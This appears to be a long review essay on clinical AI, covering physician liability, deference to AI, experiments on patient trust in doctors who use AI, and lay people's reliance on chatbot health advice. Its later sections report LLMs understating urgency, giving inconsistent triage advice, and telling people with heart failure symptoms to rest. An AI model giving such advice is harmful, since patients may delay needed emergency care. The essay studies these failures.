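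Some of this predates the November call. Nashville Medical News reported on an earlier AMA policy that assigned liability to whoever mandates the use of AI. A few weeks before the call, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) described an AMA framework that divided responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targeted indemnification clauses, under which a customer agrees to cover a vendor's legal losses.

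The AMA's best argument is that doctors can't catch every mistake. An AI might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete lab results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor might have no way to check what information it used. Making the doctor pay for such an error would not prevent the next one, whereas the developer or hospital might be able to fix the cause. Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

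An obvious objection is that doctors who face no penalty for following bad advice have less reason to check it. Whether they would face a penalty depends largely on what "as intended" means. If the instructions tell doctors to review every recommendation, a doctor who accepts one without reviewing it has not used the product as intended and would have no protection. Lawyers would then argue about how much review was enough, much as they argue about negligence now.

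The proposal also fits poorly with the AMA's other positions. In June 2026, the AMA adopted policies that AI should assist physicians and remain under their oversight. One speaker at an AMA panel said that physicians using AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics. Doctors can reasonably ask for authority over a decision without accepting blame for errors they could not have detected, but it is harder to justify protecting them from blame for errors that ordinary checking would have caught.

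If the law protects the doctor and a contract like the one in Alabama protects the developer, an injured patient may have nobody to sue. Compulsory insurance would help only if the law also made the developer liable. Even then, the patient might have to prove a fault in a system that is hard to inspect.

Finally, the shield might not protect the radiologists in Bernstein's experiments. Those who faced the highest risk had overruled an AI that was right, so the AI product had not injured the patient. A law that protected only doctors who follow an AI would increase the pressure to defer to it. Legislators could reduce that pressure by also protecting doctors who record a sound reason for disagreeing.

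### Whether disagreement needs a reason

Philosophers also disagree about what a doctor should do when a more accurate AI reaches a different conclusion. Linda Zagzebski argues that when someone else is more reliable on a question, their belief should replace your own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. People who weigh the two will sometimes overrule the more reliable person, and will be wrong more often than if they had followed that person. On this view, a doctor needs a special reason to disagree with a more accurate AI, since a doctor who overrules it on opinion alone will be wrong more often than right, and the patient bears the risk.

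Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that people who set aside their own reasons have no way to recognize an expert's outrageous mistake. Lackey would treat experts as advisers and weigh their views as evidence. Both philosophers were writing about human authorities, but the objection applies well to software. A doctor who has stopped thinking about the scan may not notice that the AI has analyzed a scan from the wrong patient.

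A rule that doctors must explain only their disagreements with the AI would also make agreeing easier, whether or not the AI was right. Only doctors who disagreed would have to write a justification, which a lawyer might later read. Requiring reasons for both would be fairer, and patients are arguably owed an explanation in either case. But it would take more time, and some doctors would probably just copy the AI's reasoning.

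An experienced radiologist may also be rightly sure that a shadow is harmless without being able to say exactly why. Someone who favors deferring to the AI can reply that the radiologist's overall accuracy already includes such hunches. A strong hunch is therefore a reason to overrule the AI only if strong hunches are right more often than the radiologist's other disagreements with it. A hospital could test this by having doctors record how sure they are each time they disagree with the AI, then checking who was right.

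How good a reason the doctor needs also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as with the referral for possible angina. So the extra blame in Bernstein's experiments isn't necessarily a bias in favor of AI. A radiologist who dismissed a correct warning had information that one working alone did not. Even if half of such warnings are false, a possible brain bleed is a good reason to look again before a patient receives t-PA.

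## How patients judge a doctor who uses AI

Patients judge a doctor when they decide whether to book an appointment, believe a diagnosis or take a medicine. Triberti and colleagues predicted that a badly handled AI adviser would lead some patients to ignore the treatment plan, so it matters whether using AI makes patients trust a doctor less.

Well before modern AI, patients thought less of doctors who used computer aids. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (2007), Arkes, Shaffer and Medow had students imagine that they might have a broken ankle or a blood clot in a deep vein. The doctor in the story used no aid, an unspecified computer aid, or one developed at a prestigious medical center. They repeated the experiment with 74 patients in a clinic waiting room, and gave 131 medical students a version in which the doctor either followed the aid or overruled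 it. Every group gave the doctor without an aid the highest rating for diagnostic ability.

That rating makes some sense, because a doctor who needs no help may well be the better diagnostician. But patients benefit from how accurate the doctor and the aid are together, and a rating of the doctor's own ability doesn't measure that. Patients might also think less of a doctor who asks for any help, even from a person, a possibility that Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) set out to test in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* The evidence suggests that patients react to the use of a computer in particular. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, cite an experiment in which participants devalued clinicians who consulted a computer aid but not those who consulted a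 human expert.

### Uniqueness neglect

One explanation is uniqueness neglect, people's belief that a machine overlooks what is unique about them. The woman with chest tightness might worry that the software will treat her as an average 58-year-old and not account for how her brother's illness began. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) tested this idea in a series of experiments, reported in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In one, they offered people a free stress diagnosis. According to *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 40% signed up when the diagnosis would come from a human and 26% when it would come from a computer, although both groups read the same accuracy figures.

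People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more strongly, which fits the explanation. The worry disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, the care was for someone else, or the AI only supported a human's decision.

In one experiment, participants chose among providers that differed in cost, in accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and in whether they were human or robotic. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, a reply to critics, report that the type of provider influenced these choices most, followed closely by accuracy, with cost far behind. A large enough advantage in accuracy could therefore overcome people's resistance to AI.

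The belief is partly right. A model can combine more details about a patient than a doctor could keep in mind, but it can use only the details that somebody has recorded.

Most of these experiments compare a machine with a human, but few patients face that choice, since their doctor normally makes the decision and may consult an AI. Several later experiments found that people judge a doctor less favorably for consulting an AI, which would be unexpected if uniqueness neglect vanishes when AI only supports a human.

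### Doctors who mention AI

In June 2024, Chen and Cui asked 1,762 American adults to imagine that they had moderate symptoms and were considering "Doctor M", who had average experience and expertise (*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, 2025). One group read nothing about AI. A second read that Doctor M did not use AI, "such as ChatGPT", when evaluating symptoms or choosing treatments. A third read that the doctor used it moderately, and a fourth that the doctor used it extensively.

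On a scale from 0 to 1, the intention to seek this doctor's help averaged 0.50 when nobody mentioned AI, 0.63 when the doctor avoided it, 0.34 with moderate use and 0.30 with extensive use. Trust in the doctor as a person and as a professional also fell. The results were similar across age, gender, education and political party.

Chen and Cui's headline figure is a difference of about 0.25 between the two groups without AI, combined, and the two groups with it. Part of that difference arises because participants favored a doctor who renounced AI, which few real doctors would think to announce. Compared with the group that read nothing about AI, the drop is about 0.18, or roughly three-quarters of a point on the original five-point scale. That is still large, but the wording suggested a general chatbot rather than a tested medical device, and participants knew almost nothing else about Doctor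 M.

The kind of system does seem to matter. *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*, a national survey experiment about family doctors in China, found that presenting the AI as a medical model made people less reluctant to seek care. Their intention to do so was fairly stable at low levels of AI use and fell sharply only when AI became the main decision-maker. In the American experiment, by contrast, moderate use was enough to produce nearly all of the negative effect.

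*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) found smaller effects. In the study, 1,276 American adults saw fictional advertisements for family doctors, which either didn't mention AI or said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 out of 5 when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.32 when it was used for administration, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment. Participants also rated doctors who used AI for any of these purposes as less competent, trustworthy and empathic, by 0.14 to 0.28 points.

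No rating differed significantly between the three uses of AI. Uniqueness neglect doesn't easily explain why people gave lower ratings to the doctor who used AI for paperwork, because such software can't overlook what is unusual about a patient's illness. They may have reacted to the word "AI", or wondered why a family doctor would advertise using it.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two earlier experiments in which only the label on the advice changed. The 2,280 participants read answers to patients' questions about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux, labelled as coming from a physician, an AI, or an AI and a physician together. Participants found the answers equally easy to understand under every label, but they rated those with an AI label as less reliable and less empathic.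 In the second experiment, with 1,230 people in the UK, participants were also less willing to follow advice with an AI label.

People rated answers labeled as the joint work of a doctor and an AI as low as those labeled as the AI's own. This need not contradict Longoni's finding about AI in a supporting role, because the joint label described a doctor supporting the AI, by revising and supplementing its answers. The label that participants liked best was false, because ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had edited them.

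In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice from a nurse more credible than the same kind of advice from an AI, but the label mattered less than whether the advice matched their intuitions.

### Whether the doctor judges first

Participants in both American experiments learned that a doctor used AI, but little about how. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) described the consultation in more detail in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*. In two experiments with 489 and 570 people in Germany, each participant imagined four visits to an eye doctor: a screening for diabetic eye disease, an emergency with a detached retina, a prediction of future health risks and a glaucoma check. Eye doctors helped write the stories, which included pictures of the retina.

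In the first experiment, the doctor worked without AI, with descriptive AI that highlighted features in the images, or with diagnostic AI that also suggested a preliminary diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision. Trust in that decision averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with descriptive AI and 5.00 with diagnostic AI. Only the diagnostic AI lowered trust significantly. It also made people more likely to feel that the doctor would neglect their individual circumstances, although this result disappeared when the researchers included participants who had misremembered what the AI did.

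Many participants wrote that they feared the doctor would rely too much on the AI. Some suggested, unprompted, that the doctor should reach a diagnosis before looking at the AI's, so as to "not be primed by the AI's suggestion". The second experiment therefore also compared concurrent use with sequential use, in which the doctor gave an independent assessment first.

| What the doctor used | Trust in the decision | Trustworthiness of the provider | Perceived neglect of uniqueness | Willingness to follow the advice |
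|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.28 | 2.93 | 5.54 |
| Descriptive AI, concurrent | 5.51 | 5.51 | 2.79 | 5.89 |
| Descriptive AI, sequential | 5.54 | 5.51 | 2.89 | 5.84 |
| Diagnostic AI, concurrent | 4.87 | 4.86 | 3.46 | 5.38 |
| Diagnostic AI, sequential | 5.35 | 5.36 | 3.07 | 5.67 |

Diagnostic AI lowered trust in the doctor only when the doctor saw its suggestion together with the images. When the doctor judged the images first, trust was at least as high as with no AI. Descriptive AI raised trust in the decision above the level for a doctor working alone, although the first experiment had found no significant increase.

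Most of these patients were in their twenties, and few had probably read research on automation bias, yet they distrusted the same arrangement that worries researchers. Their lower trust may reflect good judgment more than prejudice against machines. Mock jurors likewise blamed a radiologist less for missing a bleed if the radiologist had first read the scan independently.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the doctor judging before using the AI and how much from the patient hearing that judgment first. The sequential doctors told the patient their own assessment before turning to the AI, and one participant found the AI reassuring "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". To separate the two, researchers could describe a doctor who judges first but keeps the assessment private until the end. If trust fell again, much of the benefit would be due to telling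 the patient first.

The German results are hard to reconcile with those for advertisements, where even administrative AI put people off. The difference may arise because the German participants read about a doctor who examined them, explained the findings and made a decision, while people who see only an advertisement may give the mention of AI more weight. The participants also differed in age and country, so the comparison can't establish the reason.

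### When the doctor and the AI disagree

Participants in the experiments above were not told whether the AI's opinion matched the doctor's. Real patients may learn that the two opinions differed, particularly if both appear in the online record.

Madanay and colleagues studied this with 1,606 American adults in April and May 2024. Participants imagined having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer, then read a report and the transcript of a follow-up conversation. A low-risk reading described a 7 mm nodule with a 1% to 2% chance of cancer and recommended another CT scan in six months. A medium-risk reading described a 9 mm nodule with a 5% to 15% chance of cancer and recommended an immediate PET-CT, a more detailed scan. Participants rated their agreement with the radiologist from 1 to 6 and the radiologist's quality from 1 to 10, and chose which scan they would have.

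| Reading | Agreement with the radiologist | Rating of the radiologist | Chose the immediate scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: low risk | 4.57 | 7.45 | 37.0% |
| Radiologist and AI: both low risk | 4.55 | 7.55 | 36.7% |
| Radiologist: medium risk; AI: low risk | 4.63 | 7.58 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist: low risk; AI: medium risk | 4.01 | 6.82 | 52.1% |

The radiologist lost support only when less worried than the AI. The AI's agreement did not increase support for the radiologist, and overruling the AI to do more testing did not reduce it on average.

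That average combines opposite reactions. About 40% of the participants were "maximizers", who generally want doctors to do everything possible, and 19% were "minimizers", who prefer to avoid treatment unless it is necessary. Compared with people in the middle, maximizers agreed more with a radiologist who wanted more testing than the AI recommended, and minimizers agreed less. But minimizers did not agree more with a radiologist who wanted less testing.

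Madanay and colleagues suggest that patients, like clinicians, may be prone to automation bias. The last two rows of the table offer a way to check, because they contain the same pair of conflicting readings with the sources swapped. Participants chose the immediate scan more often when the radiologist gave the high-risk reading (64.5%) than when the AI did (52.1%), which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had simply deferred to the AI. They gave more weight to the radiologist's opinion, but the AI's high-risk reading still raised the share choosing the immediate scan by 15 points over the radiologist's low-risk reading alone.

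A patient who doesn't know which reader is more accurate can reasonably want the extra scan after such a warning. Hearing one estimate of 1% to 2% and another of up to 15% is alarming whether the higher one comes from an AI or a person. To test whether the source matters, researchers could tell another group that a second human radiologist had given the higher estimate. If agreement with the first radiologist fell just as much, patients would be reacting to a frightening second opinion and not to AI in particular.

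For the doctor, the result adds to the legal pressure to order more tests.

In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 135 American adults to discuss everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", an LLM playing a doctor. Dr. Alex held a short session of cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and recommended the therapy to them. Dr. Alex then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

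When CareBot disagreed with the doctor, participants saw the medical question as more uncertain, which lowered their trust in the doctor. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but thought the doctor seemed lazier. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* attributes the impression of laziness to disagreement instead. The paper's abstract, which attributes it to agreement, is the better guide. That version makes sense because a doctor who asks a machine and gets the same answer may seem not to have needed to ask. It also fits the earlier finding that patients think less of doctors who consult a computer.

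The experiment was small, and its doctor was a chatbot. The effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex humanlike. That gives some reason to expect the same effects with real doctors, but although more than half of the participants found the chatbot humanlike, it was still not their physician. A disagreement about therapy for everyday stress is also much less frightening than one about a lung nodule. The effect of disagreement on uncertainty was strongest in people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

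The researchers differ on how a doctor should tell a patient about a disagreement with the AI. Chen suggests that the doctor could convey it indirectly, by saying that one of the tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring together. S. Shyam Sundar, a coauthor, suggests pointing it out and explaining the likely reason, for instance that the AI learned mainly from patients unlike this one. The indirect wording may protect trust, but partly by leaving the patient unaware that the AI reached a different conclusion. Sundar's approach gives the patient a reason to prefer the doctor's view, provided the reason is true and not invented to win the argument.

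### Trust, preference and following advice

A patient can distrust the way a doctor reached a decision and still do what the doctor recommends. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) asked 1,185 American adults separately about trust, preference and intended action. Each participant read six scenarios, on lung cancer, colon cancer, sepsis, depression, heart failure and vaccination against a respiratory virus. The doctor decided alone in two scenarios, used a risk calculator in two, and used AI in two.

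Participants trusted the doctor alone most, the doctor with a calculator less, and the doctor with AI least. But when asked which they would prefer, they chose the doctor with a calculator most often in five of the six scenarios (46% to 54%). In the sixth, depression, 42% preferred the doctor alone and 40% the doctor with a calculator. Across the six scenarios, only 18% to 21% preferred the doctor with AI.

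People's stated likelihood of taking the recommended action varied much less than their trust in the doctor. Rossi and colleagues used a doctor with a calculator as the baseline for both the doctor alone and the doctor with AI, so dividing their odds ratios compares the latter two directly. The odds of trusting the doctor with AI were less than half the odds of trusting the doctor alone (0.59 ÷ 1.35 = 0.44). The odds of being likely to take the recommended action were almost the same for both (0.84 ÷ 0.88 = 0.95).

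Likewise, no form of AI in either German experiment made people significantly less willing to follow the doctor's advice than they were with no AI, even when trust fell. Schaffernak and colleagues think this is likely because every story ended with a worrying finding that required action, and people may accept a treatment as a precaution even if they dislike how the doctor arrived at it. The lung-scan experiment suggests that people could be more resistant when an AI-assisted doctor says that nothing needs to be done.

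Reis and colleagues found that an AI label made participants less willing to follow advice. But when participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, 19.3% saved the link to the physician's service, 18.5% the AI's and 22.9% the joint one, and these differences could have been due to chance. The result is only mildly reassuring, because saving a link shows curiosity and doesn't commit anyone to taking a medicine.

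Preferences can also depend on how researchers describe the options. Rossi's participants read that risk calculators "use simple math" and can easily explain their predictions, whereas AI cannot always explain its rules. This description fits many systems, but it may have increased the preference for calculators, and participants might have viewed the same prediction more favorably under a different name.

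### Patients who accept AI as a tool

Patients are much more accepting when researchers simply ask them whether a doctor may use AI. Chen and Cui cite a survey in which 94% of patients would accept AI assistance in skin cancer screening, while 41% would accept AI working alone. In another study, on neurosurgery, 47.7% would accept AI assistance and 17.7% would accept full automation.

Stroud, Minteer and colleagues held online focus groups with 42 American patients in late 2022 for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025). The patients discussed tools such as a stethoscope that classifies heart murmurs and a monitor that estimates the risk of sepsis after surgery. They generally had a favorable view of doctors who used AI. All had volunteered for a research registry and about four in five had a university degree, so they were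 not typical patients.

These answers don't necessarily contradict the experiments. Someone can accept a doctor who uses AI and still rate that doctor 3.2 out of 5 and another doctor 3.6. A survey question about acceptance also lets people consider the benefits, whereas an experiment that adds one sentence about AI to a description measures a first reaction. In the German experiments, average trust was above the middle of the scale in every condition.

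When Rossi and colleagues invited open comments, more participants raised concerns about the quality or reliability of doctors' decisions (25%) than of AI's (19%). Only about 2% mentioned a lack of personalization with AI, which is surprisingly few if uniqueness neglect is a main cause of resistance. But the researchers gave each comment only one code, so they may have missed some people who had this worry among others.

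Familiarity with AI may not remove the remaining reluctance. In Chen and Cui's experiment, the loss of trust was smaller among people who used AI often, but people who like AI are also more likely to use it. *Changes in the acceptance of artificial intelligence in medicine* compared surveys from Japan in 2018 and 2025. The public rated its own knowledge of AI higher in 2025, but its willingness to use fairly autonomous medical AI had not changed significantly.

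### Telling patients

Patients want to know when a doctor uses AI, though the doctor might be tempted not to mention it if doing so lowers trust. In Stroud's focus groups, 28 of the 42 participants considered it important to hear about every use of AI in their care, and 31 considered it important that the clinician explain how an AI result had affected a decision. They also asked who had made the tool, how accurate it was, and whether it had been tested on people like them.

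The experiments on doctors who mention AI compare disclosure with cases where the patient never finds out. A patient who later discovers the AI's report in the medical record may lose more trust than if the doctor had explained it early on. Testing this would require another group that first reads about the consultation without any mention of AI and then learns that the doctor had used it. Until someone runs that comparison, the results are weak support for not telling patients.

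A doctor who says only "I use AI" gives a patient little to judge by. A doctor who says "I looked at your scan first and thought it was clear, and then the software agreed" tells the patient who made the decision and whether the two opinions were independent. The statement has to be true, and reading the scan first takes extra time. Rossi and colleagues also recommend explaining what the tool adds, how well it works for people like the patient, and that the clinician remains in control.

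### Imagined and real consultations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people imagining that they are ill. They are not in pain, have no history with the doctor, and lose nothing by giving a low rating. *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians* notes that someone truly at risk of AIDS might prefer a machine because it is easier to tell it about risky sex, or might prefer an experienced human physician because survival matters more than embarrassment. A volunteer who only imagines the risk may have neither concern.

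Schaffernak's group set its consultations in unfamiliar clinics so that feelings about real doctors would not affect the answers. This made the experiment cleaner, but it also removed the relationship that might protect a doctor's reputation. *Exploring Primary Care Patients’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, which combined interviews and similar studies, found that many patients valued an emotional connection with their physician and that body language helped them feel supported, and a written vignette can convey very little of either.

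There is some evidence that people's reactions to hypothetical cases carry over to real ones. The patients in Arkes's waiting room reached the same verdict as the students, although they too were judging a doctor in a story. When Longoni offered people a real stress diagnosis, fewer signed up if a computer would provide it, but the computer replaced the human instead of assisting one.

Studies of actual patients have so far been small or have asked a different question. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* surveyed men with localized prostate cancer at one Belgian university hospital and obtained 51 complete responses. The men's own urologists helped recruit them, which may have favored patients who already trusted the hospital. Most had little direct experience of AI and were discussing how doctors might use it in the future.

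In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people who had asked an AI about their symptoms described their consultations with a doctor. Most said that using the AI had strengthened or at least maintained their trust in the doctor. One participant with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news, but both the AI and the doctor thought recent meals were the likelier cause, and their agreement made the doctor's diagnosis easier to accept. In the lung-scan experiment, by contrast, agreement from the AI did not improve people's opinion of the radiologist. Patients who choose to consult an AI presumably already have some faith in it, so its agreement may mean more to them.

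None of these studies tracked whether patients took the treatment after their own doctor had used AI. A clinic that already uses AI could study this by randomly varying how its doctors explain the AI to patients, then recording who collects the prescription, attends the follow-up or seeks a second opinion.

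## Patients who rely on an AI's advice themselves

Patients can also defer to an AI with no doctor involved. Suppose the woman with chest tightness had described it to an LLM at home, and the LLM had suggested a strained muscle. She might never have booked an appointment. Or she might have told the doctor she had probably pulled something, and the doctor might have anchored on the AI's explanation before forming their own. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which about one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month.

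### Telling good answers from bad

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how well lay people judge an AI's medical answers. The researchers took 150 questions patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had an LLM answer each one. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, of which 56% counted as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. The researchers then ran three experiments, each with 100 people, using 30 answers from doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

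In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They did about as well as chance, guessing correctly 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones. They rated their confidence at about 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In the second, participants rated the answers without knowing the source. They found the high-accuracy AI answers more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors', and the low-accuracy ones about as good as the doctors'. They also said they were likely to follow the low-accuracy answers, including potentially harmful advice, and to seek unnecessary medical attention. In the third, participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more if they believed a doctor had given them.

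In the second experiment, these people didn't know that a machine had written any of the answers, so they weren't deferring to one. They failed to notice that some answers were poor. "Low accuracy" answers weren't always wrong, though, since an answer fell into that group if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe" accurate and the fourth marked it "yes". The doctors' answers were also an easy standard to match, because they were short forum posts. One in the 2024 preprint, on taping an athlete's fingers, has so many typing errors that it is hard to follow.

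*Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026) compared lay and expert ratings of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Five physicians saw clear differences in quality among the three, while ten lay people rated all three favorably. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand, so a patient who judged by clarity would sometimes have preferred the worse answer. With Gemini, though, lay people put more trust in the answers that physicians rated more accurate. With only ten lay raters, whose average age was about 25, the study can't settle which pattern is typical.

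### From the model's knowledge to the patient's decision

Shekar's participants read answers to other people's questions, but patients have to ask their own, which is a large part of the difficulty. Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues gave each of 1,298 British adults one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different LLM, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Doctors had already agreed on the right action and listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

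| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one when talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

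The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using LLMs (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). All four groups did about equally well at choosing the right action.

The first fall in the table, from about 95% to 69% on average, happened because participants didn't give the models all the relevant information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The second fall happened because participants often left a relevant condition out of their answer even though the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did barely better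 than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

Much of this is closer to under-reliance than to over-trust. If participants had copied down every condition the model mentioned, they would have included a relevant one about 69% of the time, twice as often as they did. But a longer list is more likely to include a relevant condition, and people can't tell from a list of conditions whether to call an ambulance.

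Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. That fits the results for naming conditions well, but it fits the results for choosing an action less well, because the models working alone were right only 56% of the time. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to the same model in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

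In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people in Germany to read a case written by a real patient and decide whether it called for emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Participants then saw a ready-made result from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and decided again without conversing with either tool. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but hardly changed with ChatGPT (54.8% to 54.2%).

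ChatGPT had received the whole case, so badly worded questions can't explain why it didn't help. Its advice may have been no better than the participants' own judgment, or they may have been unable to use it, and we can't tell which from these percentages. The Ada result shows that lay people can benefit from advice that is usually right. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%), and its users ended up not far below that.

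### Newer models

These experiments used models that are now old. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models, including GPT-5.5, on patients' questions about breathing problems. The models answered many questions accurately and safely, and GPT-5.5 did best. But all three sometimes understated how urgent a problem was, overlooked warning signs or made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk cases.

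No patients took part in that test, so it measures only how the models perform on their own. Bean and colleagues showed why this matters by rerunning their experiment with LLMs playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants had. The simulated patients' scores on each scenario also didn't predict how real people would do. The researchers say it is unclear whether more capable models would help real users or just widen the gap between how well the models perform alone and how well people do with their help.

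*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the gap between a patient's raw account and the orderly case a model needs the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. In a 1975 outpatient study it cites, doctors used the referral letter and the history to reach a diagnosis that matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients. The paper therefore proposes judging newer models on whether they ask the key questions first and correct a patient's unsafe plans, but its own tests also had no human users.

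*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on preset safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging because a chatbot that asks the questions relies less on patients knowing what to mention. But Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Patients using a chatbot alone at home would also have no physician to make those corrections.

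### Taking the AI's opinion to the doctor

*More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study, followed patients in China who used LLMs before, during and after medical visits. One woman asked two LLMs about her symptoms. Both stressed that the problem was serious and recommended an immediate ear examination, and she promptly went for one. Another participant had an LLM explain the advantages and drawbacks of three surgical options. Appointments at large Chinese public hospitals are typically brief, and patients may see a different doctor each time, so doctors have little opportunity to examine an opinion the patient has formed at home.

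An AI's advice can improve the consultation. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, by Ding and Wang, draws on interviews with 48 Chinese users of AI. One of them had severe gum pain at night and learned from an AI that irrigation could be an alternative to losing the tooth. The next day, the dentist recommended extraction. The patient dreaded this and asked about irrigation, which the dentist agreed to try. Without the AI, the patient might not have known to ask about it.

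But many of the interviewees hid the source of their questions. One worried that the doctor would take using an AI as distrust and treat them differently. Those who told their doctors generally got fuller explanations, though their doctors may have been more approachable to begin with. Hiding the source also matters for the diagnosis. If the woman with chest tightness says the pain "feels muscular", the doctor needs to know whether she is describing a sensation or repeating something she read.

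Ding and Wang also surveyed 546 adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms and had seen a health professional in the previous six months. On five-point scales, people who reported one point more agreement between AI and doctor reported 0.15 points more trust in physicians (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). People who rated AI one point higher for helping them understand the doctor's reasoning reported 0.20 points more trust (0.12 to 0.28).

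These associations are small and based on self-reports, and they don't show that agreement causes trust. Patients who already trust their doctors may be more likely to see agreement. The AI consultation and the medical visit didn't have to concern the same illness. All the main measures were also positively correlated, which would happen if some people gave high ratings throughout.

The finding that people rarely sided with the AI when it disagreed with a doctor comes only from the interviews, because the survey didn't ask about particular disagreements. Most disagreements that interviewees described were minor, such as a different choice of medicine, and people usually responded by asking the doctor to explain or by seeing another one. The main exception was a patient with radiating pain. An AI suggested shingles, but the first physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination as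 well. A second physician confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and the breast examination found nothing wrong. The patient then trusted the first physician less, although checking for something more dangerous may have been the right decision.

Two-thirds of the interviewees were 25 or younger, and all had volunteered to talk about using AI, so older or sicker patients may respond differently. Agreement between the AI and a doctor can also mislead patients who don't mention the same symptom to either.

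### False-reassurance anchoring

An AI's advice may do the most harm to people who never reach a doctor. *Development of the perceived AI–physician consistency and trust scale for cardiology* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "false-reassurance anchoring" for one way this could happen. An LLM typically offers several possible causes of a patient's symptoms, from harmless to serious. The patient settles on the most harmless one, such as acid reflux instead of heart failure, and takes it as a reason to stay home.

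The idea comes from the researchers' intensive care unit in Nantong, China, which repeatedly admitted patients whose heart failure had worsened over days or weeks. Families reported that an LLM had attributed the warning symptoms to reflux, menopause or nervous exhaustion and advised rest. The researchers say these observations were unsystematic and call their explanation a hypothesis.

Intensive care staff see only the patients who were falsely reassured, not those whom an AI reassured correctly or sent to a doctor in time. The families' accounts also don't quite match the proposed mechanism, in which patients pick the most comforting item from a list. If the LLM itself blamed reflux and advised rest, the patient followed wrong advice.

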